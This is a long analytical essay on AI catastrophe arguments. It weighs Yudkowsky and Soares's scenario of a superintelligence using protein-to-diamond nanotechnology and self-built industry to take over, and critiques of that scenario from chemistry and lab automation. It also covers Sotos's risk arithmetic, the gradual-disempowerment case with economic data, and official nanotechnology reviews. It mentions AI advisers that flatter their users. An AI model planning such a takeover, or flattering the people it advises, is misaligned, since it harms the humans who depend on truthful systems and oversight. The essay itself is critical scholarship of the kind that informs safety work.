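Yudkowsky presents the scenario as a "lower bound", meaning that a superintelligence could do at least this much and would probably find something faster that people cannot foresee. He does not predict that events would follow this course. He chose nanotechnology because others had already calculated some of what molecular machines could do.

Yudkowsky and Soares explain the idea at length in *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They write that it "isn't critical" to their argument, and the takeover story in the book doesn't use it.

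Still, if a superintelligence could not get from proteins to diamond-like machines in a useful amount of time, the scenario would not set a lower bound. Objections from chemistry are therefore relevant, although they cannot rule out other routes. The supplement also predicts that a superintelligence would most likely find some technology at least as powerful as nanotechnology, and this prediction needs more support than a claim about what is possible.

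Yudkowsky has another reason for using nanotechnology as his example rather than an engineered disease. A superintelligence that killed the people who run power stations and chip factories would soon stop working, so it would need its own industry first. Machines that multiply using sunlight and air might provide one. In this argument, replication is a fast way to build an economy without people, as well as the means of destruction it is in Freitas's scenarios.

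### From proteins to stronger materials

Yudkowsky and Soares start from what living things can already do. An alga is a solar-powered factory about a thousandth of a millimetre wide, and a population of algae can double in less than a day. Its ribosomes make proteins, and in other organisms proteins help to produce non-protein materials, such as the mineral in bone and the lignin that stiffens wood. Yudkowsky and Soares infer that a clever enough designer could use ribosomes to make small tools, use those to make better ones, and eventually build arms that place single atoms. They argue that evolution would have missed this route because a half-built arm is no use to a cell.

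Yudkowsky and Soares cite Freitas's 1998 design for an artificial red blood cell to show how far life may be from physical limits. The cell would store gas at 1,000 atmospheres in a tiny vessel of diamond or a similarly hard crystal. Freitas calculated that it could deliver 236 times as much oxygen as the same volume of natural cells. They accept that this exact design might well fail, but expect that some design could greatly outperform blood.

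They are less careful with Freitas's work on replicators. They write that his airborne machines could both block the sunlight within three days and eat all living matter. Freitas treated these as separate scenarios, and the machines that block the sunlight would feed on air. With a realistic amount of sunlight, his equations give 11 days instead of three.

Bone and wood also support the proposed route less than they seem to. Enzymes make the ingredients of the lignin in wood, but those ingredients then join in an irregular pattern, without a protein placing each atom. No organism has gone from making materials with enzymes to positioning atoms with arms, and no engineer has demonstrated that step.

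There was a long argument about whether the stronger machinery would be worth having. Yudkowsky often says that "static cling" holds proteins together, while diamond has strong covalent bonds, in which atoms share electrons. A critic objected that every protein's chain is covalently bonded too, and that it is mainly the folding that depends on weaker forces. Yudkowsky replied that a structure fails at its weakest joint, so one made of steel beams fastened with sticky tape is only as strong as the tape.

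This is a fair answer about pulling a protein complex apart, but a material can be strong in one way and weak in another. *re: Yudkowsky on biological materials* points out that a large diamond crystal has lower impact strength than some materials made of proteins. When another reader raised the toughness of bone, Yudkowsky admitted he had not expected diamond to do worse. A physicist in the discussion thought well-designed carbon composites would beat bone, tooth and spider silk, but by less than a factor of ten, far less than the difference in bond strength would suggest.

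Yudkowsky is probably right that tiny machines could be stronger than cells. But strength would not help a machine make its own parts, and enzymes work because they are flexible. A replicator also does not need to be strong to be dangerous, as the warning about mirror bacteria shows.

### Calculations that take weeks and experiments that fail

In 2023, a computational physicist who simulates materials at this scale published an assessment of the diamondoid scenario, after asking Philip Moriarty why his group had given up on diamond. The physicist doubted that an AI could invent such machines quickly, but did not claim that they were impossible.

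One reason was that theory cannot replace experiment. Physicists know the quantum equations that govern chemical bonds, but they have to use approximations for all but the smallest systems, and a good simulation can take a supercomputer days or weeks. With the most common method, computing time grows roughly with the cube of the number of atoms. One simulation of a 200-atom diamond surface took more than 100,000 hours of processor time. With cubic growth, simulating Drexler's replicator of nearly 150 million atoms would take about 4 × 10^17 times as long. Nobody would simulate a whole machine this way, because faster methods are good enough for the parts where no bonds are changing, but those methods add their own errors.

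Experiments are slow for more ordinary reasons. People have to order parts, wait for delivery, prepare samples, maintain the equipment and work out why the last attempt failed. The cause may be something no simulation includes, such as a colleague contaminating the samples. Robots could do much of this work, but someone would first have to build the robotic laboratory without nanotechnology.

The physicist also doubted that a biological first stage would make the later chemistry easier. Diamond-building tools that fuse when they touch would still fuse if a protein machine held them, and a computer-controlled microscope holds a tool more steadily than a floppy protein would.

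The physicist guessed that at the pace of research in 2023, Drexler-style machines were at least 60 years away, if they could work at all. The physicist's discussion of how AI might speed this up covered roughly the next decade and assumed no intelligence explosion. Some readers objected that this left out the scenario that worried them. The physicist replied that the post examined one proposed method of killing people and was not meant to refute AI risk as a whole. This leaves open how much the failure of one method should lower confidence in the overall conclusion.

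Other readers replied that a machine could easily wait a few weeks for a simulation, and that AI might find much better approximations. Protein folding offers a precedent. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 accurately predicted many protein structures without simulating the folding, although critics had questioned whether even a superintelligence could predict them without planet-sized computers. But AlphaFold 2 had learned from more than 100,000 structures that scientists had determined by experiment over decades. Nobody has a comparable collection of results for mechanically guided reactions, so an AI would have to gather the data first or find a method that needs much less.

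### How much waiting thought can replace

In *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, another part of the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence could spend less time waiting for experiments by learning more from existing data, running many quick tests at once, or building a device that works whichever of its theories is true. They cite the Human Genome Project, which finished two years early because researchers kept improving their methods and equipment. But the project still took 13 years of the 15 originally planned.

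Their other example is Einstein, whose theory of general relativity explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit before astronomers tested the theory during the eclipse of 1919. Careful thinkers could have accepted it without waiting for that test. Molecular machinery presents a different problem. The basic theory is not in doubt, but engineers lack a way to calculate its consequences for millions of atoms, and they don't know what goes wrong in a real apparatus.

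How quickly a superintelligence could develop molecular machines depends heavily on how much of the work is waiting for experiments. Suppose people would need 60 years to develop them, and a superintelligence thinks 10,000 times as fast. The project would still take 30 years if half of those 60 years were spent waiting for experiments, but only about seven months if 1 per cent were. Running more experiments at once would shorten both times, and nobody knows which is closer to the truth.

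Epoch AI's *the missing half of ai futurism debates* suggests making such disputes more precise by defining one technology, stating what the AI can do and what equipment it has, and then estimating the time or resources it would need. Neither side has done this for molecular machines. The physicist's estimate of 60 years leaves out advanced AI, and Yudkowsky and Soares say only that they don't expect testing to take all that long.

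### What has changed since 2023

The physicist's estimate of 60 years now looks less secure. The physicist said that placing even one pair of carbon atoms on a surface had so far proved too hard. CBN Nano has since done this repeatedly, though on silicon instead of diamond. The estimate was also based on the pace of a field with hardly any researchers, so part of the 60 years was due to lack of work on the problem rather than its difficulty. More researchers, human or artificial, could shorten that time without an intelligence explosion.

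AI has made much more progress with the first stage of Yudkowsky's scenario, the design of proteins. Specialised programs could already do this. In *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published in November 2026, OpenAI showed that general-purpose models can do it too, using reasoning and ordinary computer code. GPT-6.2 designed small proteins to attach to five chosen target proteins. The detailed results come from 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), a Chinese news report. Specialised models supplied the amino-acid sequences and chose which candidates to test. Of the 322 designs tested in the laboratory, 35 (10.9 per cent) bound their targets, with at least one success for each target.

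The original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised program, reported 19 per cent. In a second round, the GPT-6 models rewrote parts of existing antibodies and related proteins, which is easier than designing new ones, and about two thirds of the new versions still bound to their targets.

A success rate of 10.9 per cent is enough for many purposes, because a batch of 30 designs has a 97 per cent chance of including at least one that works, if each succeeds or fails independently. Little is lost when a design fails, and a standard test can identify the failures.

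A replicating machine would have to do much more than a binding protein, which only has to fold into a stable shape and stick to its target. It would also have to capture energy, make its own ingredients, build all its parts in the right amounts, put them together and copy its instructions. A bacterial ribosome alone contains more than 50 proteins and three large RNA molecules, and it cannot reproduce without the rest of the cell. In 2016 researchers started with a working bacterium and cut its genome down to 473 genes, close to the fewest it could live on, but they did not know what 149 of them did. If a designer had to get ten new parts right at once, and each had an independent 70 per cent chance of working, all ten would work about 3 per cent of the time. Testing the parts separately avoids that problem, but does not show whether they will work together.

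A better binding protein also does not bring anyone much closer to diamond machinery. It would help with the first stage, which takes place in water and has examples in nature to copy, but nature has no examples of the later stages.

### Laboratories that run themselves

*Contra EY*, a reply to Yudkowsky, argues that an AI would depend on "imperfect human hands" for its research until it had machines like the ones in his scenario. Relying on people would be the source of delay, as *Contra EY* says, but laboratories now need fewer people to do their work.

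*Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed* (Sisson, 2026) describes the A-Lab in Berkeley, California, where robots mix powders, bake them, examine the products and use each result to choose the next experiment. The lab works about 100 times as fast as a human researcher. When a rack jams or a sample spills, the robots often cannot recover, and a student has to log in and try to fix the problem. The lab's best-known paper, which announced dozens of new materials in 2023, needed a correction after outsiders questioned whether the materials were new.

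Other systems work with living cells and proteins. *Från hypotes och experiment till nya upptäckter* (2026), from the Swedish university Chalmers, reports on a robot scientist there that forms hypotheses about yeast, proposes experiments to test them and learns from the results. Zhang's *AI智能体自主完成湿实验室闭环测试* (2026), a Chinese newspaper article, describes Google's AI agents designing molecules and testing them with a liquid-handling robot. In one round the system wrongly concluded that it had found a better molecule. A control test exposed the mistake, the system changed its design rules, and the next round went better. The physicist in 2023 expected that working out what went wrong with experiments would remain a large part of the work, and this is a small case of an AI doing it. People still checked the designs and supervised the robot.

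Even so, AI has advanced faster in mathematics than at the laboratory bench. Axios' *GPT-5 demonstrates ability to do novel lab work* (2025) attributed the slower gains in biology to the need for real experiments. Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, explains that a computer can check a proposed mathematical solution at almost no cost, while a biomedical test is slow and expensive and may settle only part of the question.

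Building with single molecules is harder to automate than working with powders or yeast. The experiments that placed carbon on silicon needed an extreme vacuum, intense cold and ready-made tool molecules. A superintelligence would probably run such a laboratory much better than people do, but it would still need the laboratory, and people who noticed what it was doing might be able to stop it.

### Whether grey goo would need AI inside it

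A writer on an online forum linked the two claims differently, arguing that replicators could threaten humanity only if the machines themselves were intelligent. A replicator has to find, identify and refine materials and then assemble a copy, and different surroundings call for different decisions. People could collect simple machines for scrap. The writer expected the danger to come from copying errors, which would let the machines evolve. One example was a machine instructed to move one kilometre west, make a copy and repeat. If an error changed the kilometre to a metre, the copies would be a thousand times as densely packed. The writer concluded that grey goo is a problem of AI alignment, and that solving alignment would solve it too.

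That reasoning works best for large machines that must handle many kinds of ore and terrain. A microscopic replicator that lived on carbon dioxide and water would have the same raw materials everywhere and would need to make few decisions. Readers pointed out that plagues spread without any intelligence, and that a computer virus repeats a method its programmer worked out in advance. The encoded blueprints that the Foresight Institute recommends would also keep the machines from evolving, but would not make them harmless.

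The author accepted that simple replicators could cause a catastrophe, but held that they would have to outsmart people to wipe them out. This assumes that people would have time to adapt their defences. If the replicators spread within days, a fixed strategy might be enough to kill everyone. Designing grey goo may well take a great deal of intelligence, human or artificial, but the finished machines could operate without it. Aligning AI would then help prevent a misaligned system from building them, but would not stop a person who wanted to.

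### One more actor among many

John Sotos, a physician and retired US Air Force colonel, argues in *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) that superintelligence would matter little if many people could already destroy civilisation. He reasons that a mind cut off from the world can harm nobody, so the danger lies in the tools it controls, such as nuclear weapons and biotechnology. People already have these tools, and a superintelligence would be one more user.

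Suppose that N independent actors could end civilisation, and that each has a probability P of doing so in any given year. The time by which civilisation has an even chance of having ended is

median years = ln(0.5) ÷ (N × ln(1 − P))

For small values of P, the median is close to 0.69 ÷ (N × P) years. With 3,000 biologists (N) and a one-in-a-million chance for each per year (P), the median is 231 years. Adding a superintelligence with the same chance shortens it by only 28 days.

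The result depends on treating the newcomer as similar to the others. Sotos recognises this and also considers a superintelligence with a 5 per cent chance each year, which he equates to adding about 50,000 biologists. He does not apply this figure to the first example, where it would have cut the median from 231 years to 13 and made the newcomer about 17 times as dangerous as the other 3,000 actors together.

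| People with the ability | Median without a superintelligence | Loss if it has a one-in-a-million chance a year | Median if it has a 5 per cent chance a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 231 years | 28 days | 13 years |
| 30,000 | 23 years | 7 hours | 8.5 years |
| 180,000 | 3.9 years | 11 minutes | 3 years |

Sotos's title therefore fits only the last row, where people are so dangerous that even a very hostile machine could add little. His figure of 180,000 is the number of people who published at least five papers involving genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015. If all of them had been able to end civilisation since then, each with a one-in-a-million chance of doing so each year, civilisation would have had only about a 14 per cent chance of surviving until the end of 2026. Its survival suggests, but does not prove, that fewer people have the ability or that they are less likely to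 use it.

Sotos also counts the collapse of civilisation as an existential threat, even though survivors might rebuild. His actors don't need to keep anything running after the destruction, whereas Yudkowsky's superintelligence has to build a new industry to replace the people who maintain it. The number of people who could start a plague is therefore not a measure of how many could build such an industry.

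His practical advice is better than his title. He expects specialised software, far short of superintelligence, to make dangerous biology accessible to more people, and he recommends restricting the tools themselves. That would help against human attackers now. It might also slow a superintelligence, which could not carry out even a brilliant plan until the materials it needed existed, giving people time to interfere.

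## The argument that being replaced by machines would cost humans control

In 2000, Joy quoted two passages that describe how people could lose control to machines. In one, people can't compete with machines for the things they need to live. In the other, they depend on the machines too much to switch them off. Unlike the takeover argument, neither scenario requires machines to pursue the wrong goals or defeat human resistance.

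The first is by Hans Moravec, who wrote that species "almost never survive encounters with superior competitors". His example was South America, where most pouched mammals died out after a land bridge let northern mammals in. He argued that in a completely free market, robot industries would compete with one another for matter, energy and space, pushing prices up until people could no longer afford to live.

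The biology is less certain than Moravec implied. Fossils suggest that South America's pouched predators had mostly vanished before northern cats and dogs arrived, and one marsupial, the opossum, spread north as far as Canada. But the economic argument doesn't depend on the analogy. Landowners usually rent to whoever pays most, and American solar developers already pay farmers several times the normal rent for cropland. This has not made food scarce, because solar farms take up little land. Food might become scarce if machine industry grew until it needed most of the land and people no longer had wages to bid for it.

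Moravec noted that governments do not leave markets completely free and could tax the robot industries to support people "in high style", perhaps for a long while. His conclusion therefore depends on whether governments would keep doing this.

The second passage is by Theodore Kaczynski. His murders are not evidence for or against his argument. Joy saw some merit in the passage, although one of Kaczynski's bombs had badly injured a friend of Joy's. Kaczynski supposes that machines can do everything better than people, and considers two cases. In the first, people let machines make more and more decisions because the results are better. Eventually the system becomes too complex for anyone to run, and turning it off "would amount to suicide". In the second, a small elite keeps control of the machines and no longer needs anyone else's work. It might kill everyone else, persuade them to have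 fewer children, or look after them like domestic animals.

People can depend on a system and still control it. A modern city would be in serious trouble within days if its electricity failed, yet governments regulate power companies and engineers replace power stations one at a time. This works because enough people understand the system to change one part while the rest keeps running. Kaczynski's first case requires people to become dependent and also lose this ability. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) describes how the loss could begin. An organisation that replaces workers with AI saves money immediately, but the loss of skills becomes a problem only later. AI-written software still depends heavily on human judgement and maintenance, and a firm that stops training juniors will eventually run out of experts.

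Joy took his worries to the computer designer Danny Hillis, who said the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them. In the modern version of the argument, gradual change is part of the danger.

### Why economies and states serve people

People vote, strike and boycott companies to keep large institutions working for them. Kulveit and colleagues think it may matter even more that these institutions depend on people. Consumers account for about 70 per cent of spending in the American economy, and for a century workers received about 60 per cent of the income. Firms have to please people with money, and most people have money because firms need their work.

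Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and even a dictator needs people to staff the police. In August 1991, Soviet special forces declined to storm the Russian parliament, an order obedient machines would have followed, and the coup the troops were supposed to support collapsed within days.

Kulveit and colleagues extend the argument to culture. Harmful beliefs have always needed living people to hold them, which limited the damage they could do. The Shakers, a Christian sect that required celibacy, shrank from several thousand members in the nineteenth century to a handful today. If machines produced and passed on most ideas, a belief could spread widely even if it ruined everyone who held it.

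Earlier machines took over particular tasks and people moved to new ones, but AI might take over the new ones too. Widespread replacement could happen without anyone intending it. A firm that insisted on human approval for every decision would lose business to faster rivals, and a country that did so might fall behind in war. Employers pay payroll taxes and minimum wages for people but not for software. Students and firms also have less reason to invest in a skill that a machine may soon have, which makes replacement more likely.

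*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that gradual scenarios assume that AI keeps advancing without interruption while people lose influence. This might not hold, because advanced chips depend on stable trade and thousands of specialist suppliers, and a society in deep trouble might be unable to keep making them. People could then regain some influence, though they would also suffer greatly.

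### A state that lives on taxes from machines

An invented example shows how the incentives could change. A country produces 100 units of wealth a year and taxes all income at 40 per cent. Its schools and hospitals cost 10 units, and without them workers would earn half as much. Machines then raise output to 500 units and take over nearly all the work.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Total output | 100 | 500 |
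| Wages | 60 | 10 |
| Income from owning machines and other property | 40 | 490 |
| Tax revenue | 40 | 200 |
| Part of that revenue that comes from wages | 24 | 4 |
| Revenue lost if schools and hospitals close | 12 | 2 |

Automation would leave the state far better able to look after people but give it fewer selfish reasons to do so. Before automation, even a government that cared only about money would keep the schools and hospitals open, because closing them would save 10 units and lose 12. Afterwards, it would close them, because that would still save 10 but lose only 2. A government that cared about its citizens would need only 5 per cent of its revenue to pay for the schools and hospitals, instead of 25.

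People who lost economic power could then lose political power too. Citizens living on state payments would be unable to put pressure on the state by striking, and the state could stop their payments. Property owners would supply 98 per cent of the revenue, so their threat to move abroad would count for more than a general strike. They could also spend some of their profits on lobbying and on the media that voters rely on. Kulveit and colleagues describe redistribution as shifting the burden, because it makes up for people's lost economic power by relying more on the state when the state has less need of them.

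*Position* (2026) proposes taxing AI by the token, the small unit of text that language models process, and urges governments to pass such taxes before they lose the incentive to care for citizens. The timing makes sense, but a tax that pays people's living costs also makes the state less dependent on them, so it would have to come with protection for their political rights.

### Pensioners, oil states and aristocrats

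Retired people show that it is possible to keep considerable influence after employers stop needing you. They have little labour to withhold, but they have votes, savings and families. In most rich democracies they receive a large share of public spending, and politicians are afraid to cut their pensions. However, working people pay for most pensions, and they have reasons to keep doing so, since they have parents and expect to grow old themselves. No country has tested whether pensions would last if hardly anyone worked.

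Being needed also does not guarantee influence. Plantation owners depended on enslaved people but gave them no rights, and Gulf states rely on millions of foreign workers who have no vote. Labour has protected people mainly where they could withhold it, by striking, moving away or refusing to fight. Kulveit and colleagues' account of history needs this qualification, but people whose labour is no longer needed would still lack this protection.

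States that live on oil revenue are the closest existing comparison. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) discusses an argument by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, who coined the term "intelligence curse". They named it after the "resource curse", the theory that countries rich in natural resources tend to become poorer and less democratic. The evidence for that theory is mixed. Citizens of Kuwait and Saudi Arabia receive generous benefits but have limited or no political power. Venezuela has become both poor and authoritarian. Norway is rich and democratic, but it was a stable democracy long before it found oil in 1969. In 2011 the political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo examined more than a century of data and found no general tendency for oil to produce dictatorship, while other researchers find that it helps existing dictators survive.

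These cases suggest that citizens whose state no longer needs them can keep their comfort more easily than their political power, and that rights are safer if people establish them before the new wealth arrives. Oil states may also make the prospects for people replaced by machines look better than they are, because the rulers of oil states still need human police and soldiers.

Ownership might protect people when wages no longer do, though it would be little help to the billions who own almost nothing. David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, cited the English aristocracy as a warning in an interview with Robert Wiblin. Aristocrats owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution, but they mostly missed out on the new wealth. Many of their families still stayed rich for generations, so this is a precedent for losing relative power but not for destitution.

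### Whether everyone would lose control

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that most people could lose influence, but doubts that everyone would. It argues that if machines do the work and own nothing, all the income goes to the human owners of capital. If machines did earn money, governments could tax away more than half of it. People with money would still decide which films and ideas to fund. The few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies could ask truthful AI advisers whether they were about to lose control and, if so, agree to stop. The paper therefore expects extreme concentration of power among humans, unless AI is misaligned. Its guess is that everyone losing control despite alignment being solved is a tenth as likely as either misalignment or extreme concentration of power.

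In the discussion of *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, one of the paper's co-authors replied that owners depend on a state to enforce their property rights, so keeping control through ownership again depends on the state. The reply added that culture shapes what people choose to buy, and that people with almost no money already influence billionaires through anonymous social media accounts. Formal power can also remain after real influence is gone. British customs officers still collect revenue in the King's name, but the King no longer has any real say in how the government spends it.

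Another reader objected that English kings did not lose their power quietly. Charles I fought Parliament and was executed, and his son James II lost the throne. Those kings lost because they depended on taxes and soldiers that other people could refuse them. A ruler with loyal machines would not have this weakness, so the example supports the paper's prediction less than it supports the critic's, which is that a few people would keep power.

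The critic also suggested, as a safeguard, that a government could use taxes on AI to give everyone some capital, require them to invest it and let them spend only the interest. Their income would then not depend on a new political decision every year. It would still depend on courts protecting small shareholders, but taking away property that everyone owns is usually harder than cutting a benefit.

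AI advisers would help people who wanted the truth and could act on it. But the critic, trying to make the best case for the paper, said companies might sell flattering advisers because customers prefer them. A leader might also hear an honest warning and still choose twenty years of power over a better outcome later. Replying to the critic, the author asked whether a government's AI would be aligned with the state as an institution or with a particular person, such as the president. Officials might end up approving whatever an AI aligned with the state proposed, while an AI aligned with the president could allow the president to become a dictator.

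*The many paths to permanent disempowerment* describes eight ways people could permanently lose control even with superhuman advisers that do not scheme against them. In these scenarios, people also know how to build AI that they can shut down, though they may not build every system that way. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) argues that people will probably have to compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with machines working alone. If these teams outperform unaided people but their work reflects their members' values less well, human values could lose influence even while every team still includes a person.

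Competition is the hardest part of the argument to judge. A company that waits for its directors to approve each decision may lose to one that does not. But the directors could let AI run the company and keep only the right to decide what to do with the profits, which would slow it very little. The paper does not explain why owners would have to give up that right too. It makes a good case that most people could lose their influence, but a weaker case that everyone would.

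In *Gradual Disempowerment Shell Games and Flinches*, Jan Kulveit complains that critics keep changing which system they expect to protect people. They expect the state to make up for lost wages, then culture to restrain the state, then the economy or the state to restrain culture. Each answer is reasonable by itself, but all three systems would be growing less dependent on people at the same time. The links between the systems can also help people, though. As long as people have votes, they can protect their incomes, which they can use in turn to defend their votes. Kulveit and colleagues explain how a decline in human control would spread, but they do not know how large a loss would start one, and they list such tipping points among the questions for research.

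The critic sees the slow pace as a reason to wait, because people will understand the problem better once it begins and will have capable AI to help. Waiting is reasonable for problems that people can reverse later, but it is riskier for political rights, since people would have to defend them with the influence they were losing. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring AI's share of the economy and of major corporate decisions, requiring human oversight of critical ones, and taxing AI revenue. They expect measures that limit AI to be mostly stopgaps, because any country that adopted them alone would give up some growth. They also say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

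### Comfortable but powerless

A commenter on *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI* complained that "disempowerment" covers two very different futures, one in which people receive less than 1 per cent of the world's income but live well, and another in which they are poor and oppressed. The commenter considered the first acceptable and more likely. Such a small share could be enough to live well on if the world economy grew a thousandfold, since 1 per cent of it would then be ten times everything the world produces today.

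The first future could still count as an existential catastrophe. Kulveit and colleagues call it an enormous loss of potential, even if life is no worse than now, because people could no longer direct resources towards goals they had chosen. Others might reply that few people have ever had much say over where civilisation goes, and that a good life matters more than having that say. This disagreement is about values, so evidence about AI cannot settle it. Sienicki and Sienicki note that any assessment involves judgements about which kinds of influence matter and whose interests count.

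The loss of control would also have to be permanent. A country that voted to let machines run its economy would not have lost control permanently if it could vote to take the work back. The loss might be permanent if nobody remembered how to do the work and the machines' owners could ignore the vote. People's comfort would also be less secure then, because they would have no way to object if the payments stopped.

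If a small elite kept control, as the critic predicts, humans as a species would not have lost it. This could still be an existential catastrophe if the elite could never be removed and used its power to close off most of humanity's possible futures.

### Replacement and assistance in the evidence so far

*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) distinguishes three stages, in which AI is only a tool, then fully automates some essential tasks, and finally automates all of them. The argument about control mostly concerns the third stage. In the first two, people may still be needed for whatever machines cannot do, and their work may become more valuable. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified economic model in which wages rise at first, then collapse before automation is complete, so rising wages would not rule out a later loss of control.

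Call centres are an obvious place to look for machines replacing workers, because chatbots can do much of the same work. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026, estimates that worldwide call-centre employment is 5.3 per cent below its December 2023 peak. The last eight quarterly readings were all lower than a year earlier, which was not true of any of the previous 62, going back to 2009. In the middle-income countries studied, half of the workers who moved on found other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay.

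By contrast, The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026) reports that outsourcing in the Philippines is still growing. The industry employed about 1.9 million people in 2025, and its association says it added about 60,000 that year. Rogelberg's *The AI boom hasn't stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor* quotes the economist Torsten Slok, who thinks AI is fuelling the expansion of overseas call centres. The figures may differ partly because the Philippine one includes other office and computing work, and because jobs can grow in one country while the world total falls.

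At its current rate, the worldwide decline would take more than 30 years to halve employment, although a decline this recent could speed up. The decline also does not show how much of the work machines do alone. If an assistant helped each worker handle 5 per cent more calls and the number of calls stayed the same, a call centre could employ about 5 per cent fewer people without fully automating any calls.

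In programming, there is clearer evidence that AI has changed how much people produce than that it has changed whether they are needed. Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found that AI tools raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, according to a September 2026 article from MIT Sloan. Downloads did not rise to match. Releases could lag behind coding because the rest of the work takes as long as before. Suppose writing code is 36 per cent of the work behind a release, and AI makes that part 2.8 times as fast. Releases would then rise by 30 per cent, and even instant coding would raise them by only 56 per cent.

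On this reading, the tools assist people who still decide what to build, test it and get it to customers. Some of the gap may instead exist because companies can now write their own software rather than buy it, and that software might never appear in figures for public releases. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) examines this shift from buying software to writing it.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of code changes each developer proposed doubled, and the share that the firm later had to undo did not rise. Human review became the bottleneck. While people review the code, they have both a job and some control over the result. If the firm let AI approve AI-written code, it would remove the bottleneck and much of that control.

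Physical work has been slower to change. The International Federation of Robotics counted 542,000 new industrial robots in 2024 and about 4.7 million in use, roughly one for every 800 workers worldwide. Most repeat a fixed set of movements in a factory. More adaptable robots have begun to work, but only on narrow tasks. In an 11-month trial that ended in 2025, humanoid robots made by the company Figure loaded more than 90,000 metal parts at a BMW factory in South Carolina. They ran for about 1,250 hours, less than one full-time employee would work in the same period. The robots replaced human labour on that task, but people still had to install, supervise and repair them.

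Amazon had a million robots in its warehouses by mid-2025 and still employed about one and a half million people. Many of the robots bring shelves to human workers, who pick out the goods. The New York Times reported in October 2025 that Amazon had internal plans to avoid hiring more than 600,000 people in the United States by 2033, while expecting to sell twice as many products. If the plans succeed, much of the replacement will consist of jobs that Amazon never creates, which layoff figures don't count.

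## How official bodies and research institutes have examined the claims

In 2003 Lord Sainsbury, the British science minister, asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering to study whether nanotechnology raised new problems for society. Prince Charles had voiced worries about the technology, and some campaigners wanted a moratorium on the whole field. The campaign group Corporate Watch (2004) alleged that Sainsbury had already decided there was nothing to worry about and wanted eminent scientists to "park" the controversy.

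The academies published their study, the Royal Society's *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies*, in July 2004. Open Philanthropy found only two pages on molecular manufacturing among its more than 100. On those pages the academies wrote that they had seen no evidence in the peer-reviewed literature that Drexler's machines were possible, and no interest from mainstream scientists or industry in developing them. They cited the letters between Drexler and Smalley, one paper by Phoenix and Drexler, and the opinion of the Harvard chemist George Whitesides, but did not cite Freitas's calculation of how fast replicators could consume the biosphere.

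Anthony Seaton, a medical scientist in the working group, recalled five years later in the Responsible Nano Forum's *A beacon or just a landmark?* (2009) that the group's physicists had been able to "deal with the grey goo story from first principles". They may have had a good argument, but readers cannot check it from the sources the academies cited.

Seaton's group found the medical hazards harder to assess because nobody understood well how tiny particles interact with human tissue, so it compared carbon nanotubes with asbestos and rounder particles with air pollution. These were the hazards the academies took seriously, and they recommended research and regulation. They did not give Sainsbury the all-clear he may have wanted. Richard Jones, the physicist who criticised Drexler's designs, regretted that the government was slow to fund the research on toxicity, because that question then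 dominated public debate and displaced discussion of nanotechnology's longer-term consequences.

### What Congress asked the National Academies

The US Congress passed a law requiring a review of the federal nanotechnology programme every three years. A committee of the National Research Council, part of the US National Academies, carried out the first, *A Matter of Size* (2006). The review mainly covered the programme's economic effects and how American research compared with other countries'. The committee also had to determine whether "molecular self-assembly" was feasible as a way of making materials and devices.

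Asking about self-assembly was an odd way to ask about Drexler's proposal, because mechanosynthesis depends on steering molecules, and in self-assembly they come together without it. The committee explains in the chapter *Molecular Self-Assembly* that it held a workshop of experts in February 2005 and then split the question into two parts. This allowed it to include four pages on "site-specific chemistry for large-scale manufacturing", which covers Drexler's factories.

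The committee identified no specific technical flaw in Drexler's calculations. But it did not think anyone could use them to predict which reactions a real factory could perform, how often it would make mistakes, how fast it would run or how much energy it would waste. It also said the work was hard to judge because Drexler was asking what future engineers might be able to build, whereas scientists usually try to discover new facts and engineers usually design things that somebody could build fairly soon.

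This also helps to explain the British finding. If a question falls outside the normal work of both scientists and engineers, few people will write journal articles about it, so a search of the journals will find little whether or not the machines are possible.

Proponents and sceptics could both quote the American committee accurately. Its main recommendation was to fund experiments that would test the abstract models, which supporters emphasised in the Foresight Institute's *National Academies nanotechnology report calls for experimentation toward molecular manufacturing*. Sceptics could point to the committee's refusal to make predictions. The committee identified no flaw in Drexler's work, but this is only modest support for him because its four-page discussion left little room for a detailed check of a technical book. Congress had also asked about feasibility, so the committee did not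 need to work out what a replicator might do to a forest.

### Two reviews to set priorities

Open Philanthropy looked at the subject in 2015 to decide whether to spend money on it. It called the result a "shallow investigation", its term for a brief look at an area before setting priorities. Nick Beckstead, who prepared it, disclosed that he had previously worked with Drexler at Oxford. The main evidence came from conversations with five people: Drexler, Phoenix, Jones, Moriarty and Adam Marblestone, an MIT scientist who also advised Open Philanthropy. Other material included three audiobooks and documents from Drexler.

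Open Philanthropy's interviewees generally thought that some form of atomically precise manufacturing was plausible in principle, but they disagreed about when it might arrive. Drexler and Phoenix thought a dangerous or transformative version might be possible within a decade if funders invested heavily and agreed on a route, while the other three expected it to take longer. All five thought it could surprise someone who followed the field closely only if a government developed it in secret. Open Philanthropy was highly uncertain whether grey goo was possible, whether atomically precise manufacturing would make it easier to create, and whether anyone would build it on purpose.

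Beckstead did not try to settle the technical dispute. Open Philanthropy says it had not carefully considered the arguments on either side or thoroughly reviewed the exchange between Drexler and Smalley. It relied heavily on Drexler's account because he had done so much of the existing work. The investigation is therefore a useful record of what five informed people believed, including two of the proposal's leading advocates, but it adds no independent evidence about the chemistry.

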